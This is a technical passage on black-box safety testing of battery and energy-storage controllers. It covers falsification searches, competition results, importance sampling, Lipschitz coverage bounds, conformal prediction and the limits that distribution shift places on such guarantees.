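The rule holds if the cell is cool or the power is low, so the score at each moment is the larger of 50 − *T* and 100 − |*P*|. With a cell at 52 °C and a power of 400 kW, these are −2 and −300, and the score is −2. The controller has exceeded its power limit by 300 kW, but the violation looks small because the score compares degrees with kilowatts. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the signals as a remedy, which requires knowing their ranges.

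The scoring method can determine whether a search finds a violation of a requirement. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) compares three methods on the same requirement, with 20 searches each and a limit of 1,000 iterations per search. An additive score led to a violation in all 20 searches, a score based on maxima in 14, and a constant score, which gives the optimiser no guidance, in none. On another requirement, however, the constant score led to a violation in all 20 searches and the maximum-based score in only 16.

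### Four runs of a battery search

The disturbance is a day of hourly prices, loads and outdoor temperatures, 72 numbers in all. Testing every combination of ten values for each number would take 10⁷² runs, so an optimiser has to select which days to simulate. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, makes a random change to the current day and keeps it if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by *d*, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−*βd*), where *β* is a setting. Keeping some of these changes helps the search escape from a region where every small change raises the robustness.

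The results below are invented, with *β* set to 0.5 per degree.

| Run | Day simulated | Hottest cell | Robustness | Optimiser's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peak of 28 °C outdoors, price spike at 19:00 | 43 °C | 17 | Starting point |
| 2 | Peak raised to 38 °C | 52 °C | 8 | Keep the change |
| 3 | Spike moved to 22:00 | 50 °C | 10 | Keep with probability e⁻¹, or 37%; here it rejects the change |
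| 4 | Run 2 with a second price spike and a load peak at 17:00 | 61 °C | −1 | Stop and report a failure |

In run 4, the controller discharges the battery at full power during the first spike, recharges it in the cheap hour between the spikes, and discharges it again. The cells overheat because they have no time to cool, even though every command is within the inverter's rating.

Optimisers like this one need only a score for each completed run. Corso and colleagues also describe path-planning methods, which build up a dangerous day step by step and branch from promising moments. These methods can reuse the first part of a run, but most need a simulator that can return to a saved state. A supplier who runs the controller on a remote server may not offer that. Another option is reinforcement learning, where a second learned program chooses each disturbance based on the current state of the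 plant. It copes better with long periods and random events, but it needs many runs and its training is sometimes fragile.

### An experiment on a battery charger

Few published studies search for dangerous behaviour in energy controllers. The closest match, *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation* (Grujic, Henning and colleagues, 2021), tests the charging control of an electric car's battery in Simulink, a simulation program. The controller followed fixed rules. It requested the maximum available current in normal conditions, 20 A under stress and 30 A to warm a cold battery, and it paused charging outside its temperature and voltage limits.

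Charging had to finish within 7.2 hours and keep the battery at or below 51 °C. For each run, the search chose a constant outdoor temperature between −5 and 40 °C and a constant available current between 10 and 100 A. Each method had 4,000 runs. The four optimisers divided this two-dimensional space into cells and subdivided the cells that looked most dangerous. HOO and POO allow for noisy results, while DOO and SOO are designed for simulations that give the same result when repeated.

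| Method | Failing runs out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 29 on average over five repeats |
| HOO | 422 to 2,132, depending on its settings |
| POO | 787 to 2,023 |
| SOO | 3,163 to 3,177 |
| DOO | 3,641 to 3,985 |

These counts overstate how well the optimisers discovered faults. Every method, including random sampling, found the same dangerous region, where both outdoor temperature and current are high. If 0.7 per cent of random runs fail, about 400 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. Grujic and colleagues wanted a method for events with a probability of one in a million or less, but failures in their charger were not that rare. They acknowledge that tests at the limits of the input ranges might also have found the region.

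A high failure count can even be a drawback. Nearly all of DOO's runs fell deep inside the dangerous region, so they revealed almost nothing about where the region begins, which an engineer needs to know to set a safe current limit. HOO, POO and SOO found fewer failures but mapped the region better.

The failure total also mixes overheating with charging that is merely slow, because the score takes the worse of charging time and temperature. The published temperature formula reaches the failure threshold at 50 °C instead of 51 °C, so a run that peaked at 50.5 °C would count as a failure although it met the requirement.

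### Tests of learned energy controllers

Researchers who train energy controllers more often test them on a few chosen changes and measure cost or profit. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) multiplies electricity prices by 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and compares the reward each strategy earns. The multiplier applies during both training and testing, so the experiment shows how well the method adapts when it can train on the new prices, but not what a frozen controller would do if prices doubled after release.

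*Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) comes closer to a stress test. The experiment adds errors to the cooling-demand forecast that the controller reads, while the simulated thermal store responds to the true demand. It does not search for the forecast error that does the most damage. The effect of training closely followed what the reward measured, which is a reason to test any safety behaviour that the reward leaves out.

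Suitable simulators already exist. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a simulated microgrid with real-world data and a detailed battery model, in which a learned controller earned more than several rule-based ones. A tester could use the same simulator but measure the margin to a temperature or voltage limit instead of profit, and let an optimiser choose the prices and loads, provided that the battery model calculates that temperature or voltage.

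### The ARCH competition

The best current comparison of search tools comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition on verifying control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools and a random-testing baseline. The rules required ten trials for each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The benchmarks include cars, a pacemaker and a steam condenser, but no battery or microgrid.

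The table compares random testing with ForeSee, a tool that avoids comparing scores in different units. In these tests, the tools could set the form of the input signals. Figures in brackets are the average number of simulations needed in the successful trials.

| Requirement | Random testing | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|
| A car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (473) |
| The gap between the last two of five cars regularly reaches 15 | 10 of 10 (15) | 0 of 10 |
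| The same gap regularly stays at 8 or more for five seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (523) |
| A neural controller brings a levitating magnet close to its target (3% tolerance) | 10 of 10 (39) | 10 of 10 (73) |
| The same with a 4% tolerance | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 (326) |
| A neural controller holds a steam condenser's pressure between 87 and 87.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The magnet gives the clearest evidence about learned controllers. With the stricter tolerance, failures are common and random testing finds them faster than ForeSee. Relaxing the tolerance by one percentage point makes failures rare, and 15,000 random simulations find none while guided search usually succeeds. In the second row random testing does better, and an operator who relied on ForeSee alone would have missed a failure that random testing finds in about 15 runs. Khandait and colleagues do not name a best method overall.

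The condenser most resembles an energy plant, and no tool that reported results found a failure in it. But its input could vary only from 3.99 to 4.01, or 0.25 per cent either side of the midpoint, so these results don't cover larger changes in the steam supply.

GLLMPro, a new entrant, uses a large language model to propose inputs. When the form of the input was fixed, it found inputs that broke the speed limit in the first simulation of all ten trials, while random testing again failed in all ten. The model was given the names of the signals, such as throttle and brake, and anyone who knows what a throttle does would try holding it open. Random inputs rarely keep it open for long enough. Knowledge of the plant may be just as useful in a battery search, where an engineer would start with hot afternoons and closely spaced price spikes.

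The comparison has weaknesses. Participants ran the experiments on their own computers, and some tuned their tools for each problem. One team examined the internal workings of each model to write its scoring functions, which a black-box tester cannot do. Benchmarks are also scarce, so *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced five artificial ones.

Even reported failures need checking. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* describes the first independent validation of the failing inputs, which uncovered several problems. In 2026, the checker confirmed none of the failures that the Part-X method reported for two fuel-control requirements. For another tool on the same model, validation failed only because the file format had rounded a throttle angle up to a forbidden value. A supplier who receives a simulated day on which the battery controller fails should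 therefore replay it from the recorded inputs before changing the controller.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may find a failure on a day that will never occur, such as one with an outdoor temperature of 40 °C at midnight in January. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely path to a failure. It needs a probability model of the disturbances as well as a simulator.

At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. A penalty lowers the total reward if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing sequence has the highest total reward.

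Suppose a battery can overheat in two ways. The first needs only a 45 °C afternoon, which occurs on one day in 10,000 and scores −9.2. The second needs a 36 °C afternoon (one day in ten), a price spike at 16:00 (one such afternoon in ten) and another spike two hours later (one time in five). These score −2.3, −2.3 and −1.6, for a total of −6.2, or one day in 500. The search should rank the second path higher, which shows the engineer that the battery can overheat in ordinary summer weather.

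The search results are only as good as the probability model. If hours are modelled as independent, each with a one in 20 probability of being hot, the calculated probability of six hot hours in a row is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. In reality, one hot hour makes the next much more likely. A search using the independent model would overlook heatwaves because their calculated probability is close to zero.

Finding the most likely failure also doesn't give the total risk. A thousand different failing days, each with a probability of one in 100,000, are together five times as probable as the path above.

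### Importance sampling

To estimate the total, a tester can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, *p*(*x*) is the probability of a day *x* in service and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests. Each failing run counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimate is

failure probability ≈ (1/*N*) · Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the failing runs

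where *N* is the number of all runs, including those without a failure.

Suppose hot days with closely spaced price spikes make up one day in 1,000 in service but half of all simulated days. Each such simulated day then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 1,000 simulated days include 50 failures, all on such days, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 10⁻⁴ a day. That is one demand on the protection system in about 27 years for each battery, or about 18 a year for the fleet of 500.

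Grujic and colleagues say that estimating a probability of about 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 10 per cent takes a million random runs or more. In the example above, about 1,900 runs would give the same precision.

A poor choice of test days can badly distort the estimate. Ordinary days have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single failure on one of them would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it 21 times as high. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning that the test distribution is inefficient. There is no such warning if the tests never include a type of day that can cause failure, because that day never receives a weight.

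The raw failure rate from a search cannot replace this calculation. More than 90 per cent of DOO's runs on the car charger ended in failure because the search concentrated on conditions where failures were likely. Grujic and colleagues left the correction for that bias to future work. The 0.7 per cent failure rate from random sampling does not reflect operating conditions either, because the test rectangle was sampled uniformly, which made an outdoor temperature of 39 °C as common as one of 15 °C.

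### Interpreting failures and clean searches

A single confirmed failure, whatever method found it, proves that the tested version of the controller breaks the requirement when connected to that simulator. This holds for requirements that something bad never happens. A simulation cannot show that a controller breaks the requirement "the cells eventually cool down", because they might still cool after the simulation stops. Adding a deadline, such as one hour, makes that requirement testable too.

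A failure found in simulation does not necessarily refute a claim about demand frequency. If the operator allows for one demand in ten years and the conditions that cause the failure occur once in a thousand years, the claim may still be true. A failure that follows from ordinary weather and prices is much stronger evidence against the claim.

A search that finds no failures proves less than one that finds a failure. The 15,000 random simulations of the speed limit found none, which supports a 95 per cent upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability, but only for inputs drawn in the same random way. They missed a failure that GLLMPro found at its first attempt. The bound does not hold when an optimiser finds no failures, because each of its tests depends on the results of earlier ones.

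Coverage measures can describe how thoroughly a search explored its inputs. One measure in the survey is the size of the largest untested gap. For a charger with two inputs, an engineer could see this gap on a plot. With 72 inputs, 1,500 runs leave almost all of the input space untested, and the gap is hard to calculate.

Part-X, which tests and subdivides the input space, also estimates what share of it leads to failure. In 2026 it gave a 95 per cent upper bound of zero for the last requirement on the gap between cars, although ForeSee and another tool, CRLFal, each found failures in eight trials out of ten. The bound was also zero for another car requirement, even though Part-X itself had found failures in all ten trials with the fixed input format. Such bounds depend on a statistical model fitted between the tested points. Khandait and colleagues did not analyse these results in depth,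 but a plant owner should not accept a bound of zero as evidence of safety.

### Simulator error and missing disturbances

A search tests the simulated plant, so errors in the simulator affect both kinds of result. The battery model used by Grujic and colleagues calculates temperature from the equation

*mc* · d*T*/d*t* = *RI*² + *Ah* · (*T*(outdoor) − *T*)

The left side is the heat the battery stores, and the right side consists of the heat from its internal resistance *R* and the heat exchanged with its surroundings. At a constant current, the battery's temperature settles at *RI*²/(*Ah*) above the outdoor temperature.

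For example, a hypothetical battery with a resistance of 20 milliohms settles 18 °C above its surroundings at full current. On a 38 °C day it reaches 56 °C, so a search in simulation finds no breach of the 60 °C limit. Once ageing has raised the real battery's resistance to 25 milliohms, the temperature rise becomes 22.5 °C and the cells reach 60.5 °C. A search that still simulates 20 milliohms misses this breach. If the simulator instead underestimates the cooling, the search will report failures that the plant would never have.

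An engineer can check a reported failure by repeating the current profile on a test battery, preferably with a lower temperature limit. If the search finds no failure, there is nothing to repeat, but the engineer can add uncertain quantities to the search, for example by letting the optimiser choose any resistance between 20 and 40 milliohms. This guards against a wrong value in the equation but not against an effect the equation leaves out. The equation has a single temperature for the whole battery, so the search cannot find a hot cell in a badly cooled corner.

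The search also cannot find failures caused by disturbances that nobody included. The 72 numbers in the battery example cover prices, loads and weather, but not a blocked air filter or a sensor that reads three degrees low. The car-charger study used only healthy cells and kept the available current constant, so it could not reveal a fault that appears when the current suddenly rises.

### Controllers that learn during the search

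Corso and colleagues assume that the controller and its environment stay fixed, so that only the disturbance affects the result. A controller that keeps learning during the tests breaks this assumption. The controller tested in run 900 differs from the one in run 1, so the optimiser's record of which days looked dangerous becomes out of date. A day that caused a failure may not cause one when replayed, and the runs without failures do not describe any single version of the controller. The controller would also be training on days the optimiser chose because they looked dangerous, which could make it overcautious in ordinary conditions.

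The tester can avoid this by restoring the same weights before every run. The result then applies to that version. At ten seconds per simulated day, a search of 1,500 runs takes a little over four hours, so it could finish well before a battery's next nightly update.

Another option is to treat the learning algorithm as part of the system under test. Each run then covers a series of days, and the optimiser looks for sequences from which the controller learns dangerous behaviour. Such a search could find a sequence of mild days after which the controller mishandles a hot one, which no search of a frozen version would reveal. However, sixty days of hourly prices, loads and temperatures contain 4,320 numbers, compared with 72 for a single day, and each run takes ten minutes. With so many inputs and time for so few runs, finding nothing would be very weak evidence that no such sequence exists.

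## What tests can say about untested cases

Suppose the supplier of the battery controller has simulated 10,000 days, and the cells stayed below 60 °C on all of them. The operator still has to decide whether the controller will keep them below 60 °C on a day that nobody simulated, and the test log alone is not enough to decide this. Several branches of mathematics can extend the results to new cases, but each needs an assumption that is not in the log.

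### Two controllers with the same test record

A second controller could give the same commands as the supplier's on all 10,000 tested days but, on one other day, charge hot cells at full power until the protection system trips. The two logs would be identical, so any calculation that uses only the log and rates the supplier's controller as safe on that day must rate the second one as safe too. A claim about an untested day therefore depends on something besides the tests, such as a belief that the commands change gradually with temperature.

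This does not make B likely. Engineers can reasonably dismiss B because nothing obvious in training on a simulated battery would single out one day. But that reason relies on knowledge of the training, and an assessor who accepts it should examine it like any other evidence.

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, prove a general version of the argument. They distinguish prohibitions, such as "never exceed 100 kW while a cell is at 50 °C or above", from obligations, such as "be able to deliver 500 kW". One test can refute the prohibition, but no test can verify it. A single run at 500 kW verifies the obligation, but no test can refute it. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, since programs have too many inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that prohibitions stay unverifiable even after infinitely many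 tests, because a controller that behaves randomly might fail on an input it has already passed. If the tester knows from another source that the controller is deterministic, the only remaining obstacle is the number of inputs. Determinism is a reasonable assumption for a frozen network, but it is false for a controller that explores at random.

Controllers like B become realistic when a situation is rare in the tests and common in service. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Suppose a battery controller fails on every day above 42 °C. Such heat occurs on one simulated day in 100,000, but on one day in 100 at a desert site. The chance that 10,000 simulated days include none is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or 90 per cent. Srivastava proves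 that no method of estimating the service failure rate can then do well for both this controller and a safe one. For at least one of them, the expected error is no smaller than

¼ × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0023 failures a day

That is more than seven times the bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a day that 3/*n* would give for the same record if the tests followed the operational profile. The supplier would need about 300,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such hot day.

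The limit is much weaker for testers who pick each input after seeing the earlier results. With the same figures, Srivastava's bound for them is about a thousand times lower, so directed tests could do better than random ones. For example, a tester who suspects that heat matters can simulate 42 °C straight away. Random tests leave the most doubt about conditions that nobody suspected.

### A bounded rate of change

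One way to exclude B is to assume that small changes in a day produce small changes in the result. Let *f*(*x*) be the safety margin on day *x*, meaning 60 °C minus the peak cell temperature. A Lipschitz constant *L* is a number such that, for any two days *x* and *y*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · distance(*x*, *y*)

If a test on day *x* has a margin of *m*, every day within a distance *m*/*L* of *x* also passes, because the margin can fall by at most *m* over that distance and so stays at zero or above.

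Six inputs might describe a day: outdoor temperature, load, two prices, and the battery's morning charge and temperature. Each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two days is the largest difference in any one input. If *L* is 80 °C and every test passes with a margin of 2 °C, each test covers the days within 0.025 of it in every input, a cell 0.05 wide. Twenty cells span each input's range, so full coverage takes 20⁶ tests, or 64 million. At ten seconds per simulated day, 100 computers would finish in about 74 days. With twelve inputs, full coverage takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ tests, and the same computers would need 13 million years.

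The number of tests needed for coverage also depends on how close to the temperature limit the controller operates. If the margin in every test is 1 °C instead of 2 °C, the input-space cells must be half as wide in each dimension, which multiplies the number of tests by 64 for six inputs and by 4,096 for twelve. A controller that earns more by running the battery hotter therefore needs more tests.

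This is practical for small energy systems. The car charger that Grujic and colleagues tested had only two inputs, so 400 tests at a spacing of 0.05 would cover both. That is a tenth of the runs that each search method used. The tester would still need a value for *L*, and the tests could not show that untested cases near the failing region would pass, because the margins there shrink to zero.

Evenly spaced tests are also wasteful, since a day with a margin of 20 °C rules out failures ten times as far in each direction as a day with a margin of 2 °C. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) uses this kind of difference to sample densely only where the proof requires it. The method certifies stability, the property that a system settles back to rest, by finding a quantity that always decreases, as a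 pendulum's energy does under friction. For one oscillator with two state variables, it needed 488 samples, while earlier work had used nine million evenly spaced ones.

The savings did not extend to every system. Hsieh and colleagues tried eight further systems with two or three variables and certified seven of them over a small region, but only four when the region's radius was ten times as large. One system with three variables used up the limit of 500,000 samples even in the smallest region. They needed 9,825 samples to certify a neural controller that steers a vehicle along a path, but even 78,182 samples were not enough to certify one that balances a pendulum. The pendulum controller reacts so sharply that its constant was around 10,000, against 10 to 100 for most of the others. A separate check using the system's equations showed that the pendulum was stable, so certification failed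 because the method needed too many samples, not because the controller was faulty.

A bounded rate of change also sets a minimum size for the region a fault affects. Aguilar Martín (2026) proves in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* that if two models with Lipschitz constant *L* differ by *η* at one point, they differ by more than a tolerance *ε* everywhere within a distance (*η* − *ε*)/(2*L*). Suppose controllers A and B both have an *L* of 80 °C, and their peak temperatures differ by 10 °C on a day when B is faulty. They must then differ by more than 2 °C on every day within 0.05 of it. With six inputs, however, this neighbourhood fills only one millionth of the space, so 10,000 uniformly random tests would miss it 99 times out of 100.

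None of this applies where the behaviour jumps. A contactor that opens, a chiller that starts or a price threshold that reverses the power flow can change the result abruptly, and then no finite *L* exists, even if the network itself is smooth. Aguilar Martín makes the same point about a cart that stops dead at a wall.

### Estimating the constant from samples

All these calculations require *L* to be known. Physics can sometimes provide it for the plant. For example, at a fixed current, each extra degree outdoors raises a battery's settled temperature by about one degree. But the controller's response may be steeper than the plant's, and a buyer who can observe only inputs and outputs has to accept the supplier's value of *L* for the controller or estimate it.

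Two tests are enough to refute a proposed Lipschitz constant *L*, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses them this way. If two days lie 0.01 apart and their peak temperatures differ by 3 °C, then *L* is at least 300 °C, so the supplier's figure of 80 °C is wrong. Tests cannot confirm a figure unless they cover every input. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that the constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so a partial sample supports a lower bound on it but not an upper one.

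Suppose the peak temperature is 45 °C everywhere except in a strip 0.00025 wide along one input, where it rises to 61 °C and falls back. There is a 78 per cent chance that a thousand random tests all miss the strip. If they do, every test gives 45 °C and the tester estimates *L* as zero, when the true value is at least 128,000 °C.

Estimates of the Lipschitz constant improve slowly with more data. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses a rule that takes the smallest constant consistent with the data. It proves that this estimate approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows without limit, but the estimate may be too low for any finite number. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a rate under additional assumptions. The probability that the estimate from *n* samples misses the constant by more than *δ* is at most 3 · exp(−*nκδ*^(2*d*−1)),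 where *d* is the number of inputs and *κ* depends on *d*. If *δ* is 0.1, *δ*^(2*d*−1) is 10⁻³ for two inputs and 10⁻¹¹ for six, so, ignoring *κ*, six inputs require a hundred million times as many samples as two to achieve the same bound.

CLEVER, a robustness score for neural networks, is a well-known attempt to do better with statistics. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the method samples the network's slopes near one input, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest, and uses the distribution's upper end-point as the estimate of *L*. The score was intended as a lower limit on the disturbance that could change the network's answer, but *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that it can exceed the true value when the sampled slopes are misleadingly flat. An operator who treated such a score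 as a guarantee could therefore clear dangerous inputs. Someone with access to the weights can instead calculate a valid upper bound on *L*, but that bound comes from proof rather than testing.

### Controller memory

The calculation with six inputs assumes that those inputs alone determine the outcome. If the controller stores data from earlier days, two days with identical inputs can have different outcomes, and each stored number adds a dimension to the test space. The adaptive controller's resistance estimate *R* adds one dimension, which raises the number of tests from 64 million to 1.28 billion. A network that stores the last 24 hourly temperatures adds 24 dimensions. With online learning, the 10,000 weights also carry information from earlier days, so they add another 10,000.

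A tester often cannot set these numbers from outside. The tester can then reach a given internal state only by feeding the controller a history that leads there, and may not know which history does. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in their method, which assumes that the tester can start the system in any state. Starting it in a chosen state can take a lot of work, and some states may never occur in normal operation.

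*Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* reports that black-box tests can recover a system's full behaviour if the tester knows all its possible inputs and an upper bound on its number of internal states, and can reset it to its starting state. A rule-based controller with the modes "charge", "discharge" and "idle" might have few enough states for this, but a single 32-bit number in memory already allows 4.3 billion. The supplier has to provide the bound, because a controller that changes its behaviour after 1,000 charging cycles behaves like a simpler one until then.

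### Exchangeable runs and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require smoothness or known memory. It assumes that test runs and service runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose a thermal model predicts each morning how hot the cells will get. The score for a day is the amount by which the actual peak exceeds the prediction. With 199 calibration days and one new day there are 200 scores, and under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The probability that it has rank 190 or lower is 190/200, or 95 per cent. The operator sorts the 199 calibration scores and takes the 190th smallest, say 3 °C. The new day's peak will exceed the prediction by no more than 3 °C with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This works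 for any thermal model, although a poor model produces large scores and a bound too loose to be useful.

For *n* calibration runs and a permitted miss rate *α*, the bound is the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. A miss rate of 10⁻⁴ needs at least 9,999 runs, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores. With exactly 9,999, the bound is the largest score. A miss rate of 10⁻⁴ a day would still mean about 18 misses a year across the fleet of 500.

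*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines this technique with the robustness score that falsification uses. The method calculates the lowest robustness over all predicted trajectories within the conformal bounds and triggers a safety override if it is negative. The paper describes conformal coverage as free of assumptions about the data distribution. Coverage requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, but it does require exchangeability, a condition that *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states explicitly.

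The 95 per cent is an average over all days, so the bound can hold less often on some kinds of day. Suppose one day in 25 is hotter than 35 °C, and the thermal model underestimates the peak by 8 °C on every one of them. The 3 °C bound then fails on every hot day but can still hold on up to 96 per cent of days overall. An operator concerned about heat can calibrate on hot days alone, but needs about 5,000 days to obtain 199 hot ones. The same remedy works for any category that occurs often enough, but not for each exact combination of prices, weather and charge, because hardly any combination occurs twice.

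Coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With 199 independent runs, about one calibration set in twenty yields a bound that holds on fewer than 92 per cent of days. An operator who wants to be 95 per cent confident of at least 95 per cent coverage has to use the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* aims for this stronger guarantee, so it assumes independent runs from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

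In simulation, the tester can make runs exchangeable with each other by generating them independently, as *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) does for a neural controller. This does not establish that the runs are exchangeable with days in service. Even a battery's first and two-thousandth days are not exchangeable with each other, because its resistance has risen in between.

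### The scenario approach

Conformal prediction bounds a quantity for an existing controller. The scenario approach helps an engineer choose a setting and shows how often that setting will fail.

Suppose an engineer wants a cap on battery power that keeps the cells below 60 °C. For each of *N* simulated days, the engineer finds the highest cap that would have been safe, and adopts the lowest of these *N* caps. The probability that a new day from the same distribution needs a lower cap is, on average, at most 1/(*N* + 1). With 300 independent days, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of future days need a lower cap.

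The method also covers designs with several settings, such as a separate cap for each temperature band. The classical theorem requires the problem to be convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable. For *d* settings, the probability that more than a share *ε* of future days violate the limit is at most

Σ C(*N*, *i*) · *ε*^*i* · (1 − *ε*)^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1

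where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* days out of *N*. To keep violations below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, one setting takes about 300 days and five settings about 910. Ten thousand settings would take about a million. A neural network's weights would not qualify even then, because training a network is not a convex problem. The method suits the short conventional program that caps the network's power better than it suits the network.

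*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a simpler result for testers who already have a controller and only want to know how often it fails. If the controller is run from *N* independent starting states and fails *k* times, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(*N* − *k*, *k* + 1) distribution. For 300 runs without a failure, the lower 5 per cent point of this distribution is 0.99, which matches the upper bound of 0.01 that 3/*n* gives for the probability of failure. Like that formula, the theorem holds only if the tests follow the operational profile.

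### Limited distribution shift

*When Environments Shift* (2026) measures distribution shift as a statistical distance between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the data encountered in service. After a shift, the calibration data no longer support the stated coverage without adjustment. Robust methods replace the assumption of exchangeability with a weaker one, that the shift is no larger than a stated amount.

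Total variation, the simplest such distance, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If it is at most *ρ*, the miss rate can rise by at most *ρ*. Suppose hot days rise from 2 to 6 per cent of the year, while the distributions within hot days and within other days stay the same. The total variation is then 0.04. To keep 95 per cent coverage in service, the operator has to calibrate for 99 per cent, which means taking the 198th smallest of the 199 scores instead of the 190th. If that raises the bound from 3 °C to 6 °C, the controller must keep the predicted peak at 54 °C instead of 57 °C, and the battery earns less on every warm day, whether or not the shift occurs.

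This approach quickly becomes unusable for rare failures, because it cannot meet a target miss rate of 10⁻⁴ if the permitted total variation is 10⁻⁴ or more, however many calibration runs there are. The density ratio, the factor by which each kind of day becomes more common, can give a better bound. In the example, hot days become three times as common and no kind of day increases by a larger factor, so the miss rate can at most triple. The operator therefore calibrates for a third of 10⁻⁴, which takes at least 29,999 runs. But the ratio is infinite for any kind of day that the calibration data could never have contained, such as a day under a tariff that did not exist at the time.

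*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* also uses a robust version, which enlarges the prediction sets to allow for every shift within a stated f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation. Someone has to choose how large a shift to allow. For one feature, such as the share of hot days, past data can guide the choice, since a rise from 2 to 6 per cent would mean about 22 hot days a year instead of 7. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that density ratios and divergences are difficult to evaluate when the data have many dimensions, which has limited practical use. A battery day has many dimensions because it is described by 72 hourly values for price, load and temperature.

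An operator can detect some shifts in operating conditions. Hess and colleagues describe the operational design domain, a formal statement of the conditions in which a system should operate safely. They report that standards for automated driving require the system to detect when it is leaving that domain and fall back to a safe mode. A battery operator could declare a domain of outdoor temperatures from −10 to 40 °C and have the controller return to fixed rules outside it. This check would catch a new temperature extreme but miss new combinations of familiar temperatures and prices.

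### Controllers that cause their own shift

Weather and tariffs change regardless of the controller. A learning controller causes a further shift because its commands determine which states the battery visits. The conformal bound can cause such a shift as soon as the operator acts on it. Suppose the operator calibrates the 3 °C bound on version 1 and then tells the controller to reduce power whenever the predicted peak exceeds 57 °C. The controller now discharges earlier and recharges at different hours. The thermal model's errors may be larger at those hours, and the 199 calibration scores came from days with the earlier operating pattern. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that updating the safety margins changes the control policy, which may change the distribution of future scores and invalidate the guarantee.

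The experiments on energy controllers described earlier do not measure this effect. The clearest measurements come from a simulated cart.

Aguilar Martín considered programs that predict how the cart moves but omit a wall. The acceptance test compared their predictions with randomly driven runs. Depending on the wall's position, between 0.24 and 32 per cent of random runs touched it. At the lowest figure, a test of 100 runs would miss the wall 79 per cent of the time. A planner that used the accepted program then drove the cart into the wall in every episode. The program predicted a large reward on the far side, so its error led the planner into the untested region.

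Assuming a bounded rate of change did not make the test adequate. For models whose rate of change was bounded by a constant of up to 5.77, the random runs ruled out an error as large as the missing wall in one part of the state space, but only 1.9 per cent of the planner's queries fell there. A battery controller that plans with a learned thermal model could have the same problem. If the model underestimates heating at high power and low charge, the controller will favour that combination because the predicted heating is too low.

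Including the rare case in the data does not always help either. Aguilar Martín also asked language models to write the prediction program from recorded runs. When the runs included contacts with a simple wall or stop, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but none of 156 attempts recovered the rule when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region. The cart and the other two test systems are small simulations, so these rates may not carry over to industrial controllers.

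Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a guarantee valid after an update. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* compares the old and new versions under the same randomness. If the update raises the score by at most 1 °C on every day, a valid 3 °C bound for the old version gives a valid 4 °C bound for the new one. The 1 °C limit must also hold on untested days, so it needs its own proof or Lipschitz constant.

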